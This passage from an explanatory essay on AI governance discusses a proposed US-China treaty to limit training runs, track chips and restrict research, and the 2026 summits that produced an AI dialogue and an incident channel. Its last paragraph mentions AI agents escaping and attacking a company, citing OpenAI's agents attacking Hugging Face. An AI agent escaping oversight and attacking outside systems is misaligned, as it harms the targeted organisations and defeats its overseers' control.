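A treaty would also have to cover research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research. Inspectors would find the research restrictions much harder to verify, because a few people can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers. But without those restrictions, better algorithms would gradually make the limit on training runs useless.

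The United States and China have not come close to any of this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

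The incident channel could still be valuable. If American agents escaped and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But each government would decide what to report, and neither has agreed to let the other count its chips.
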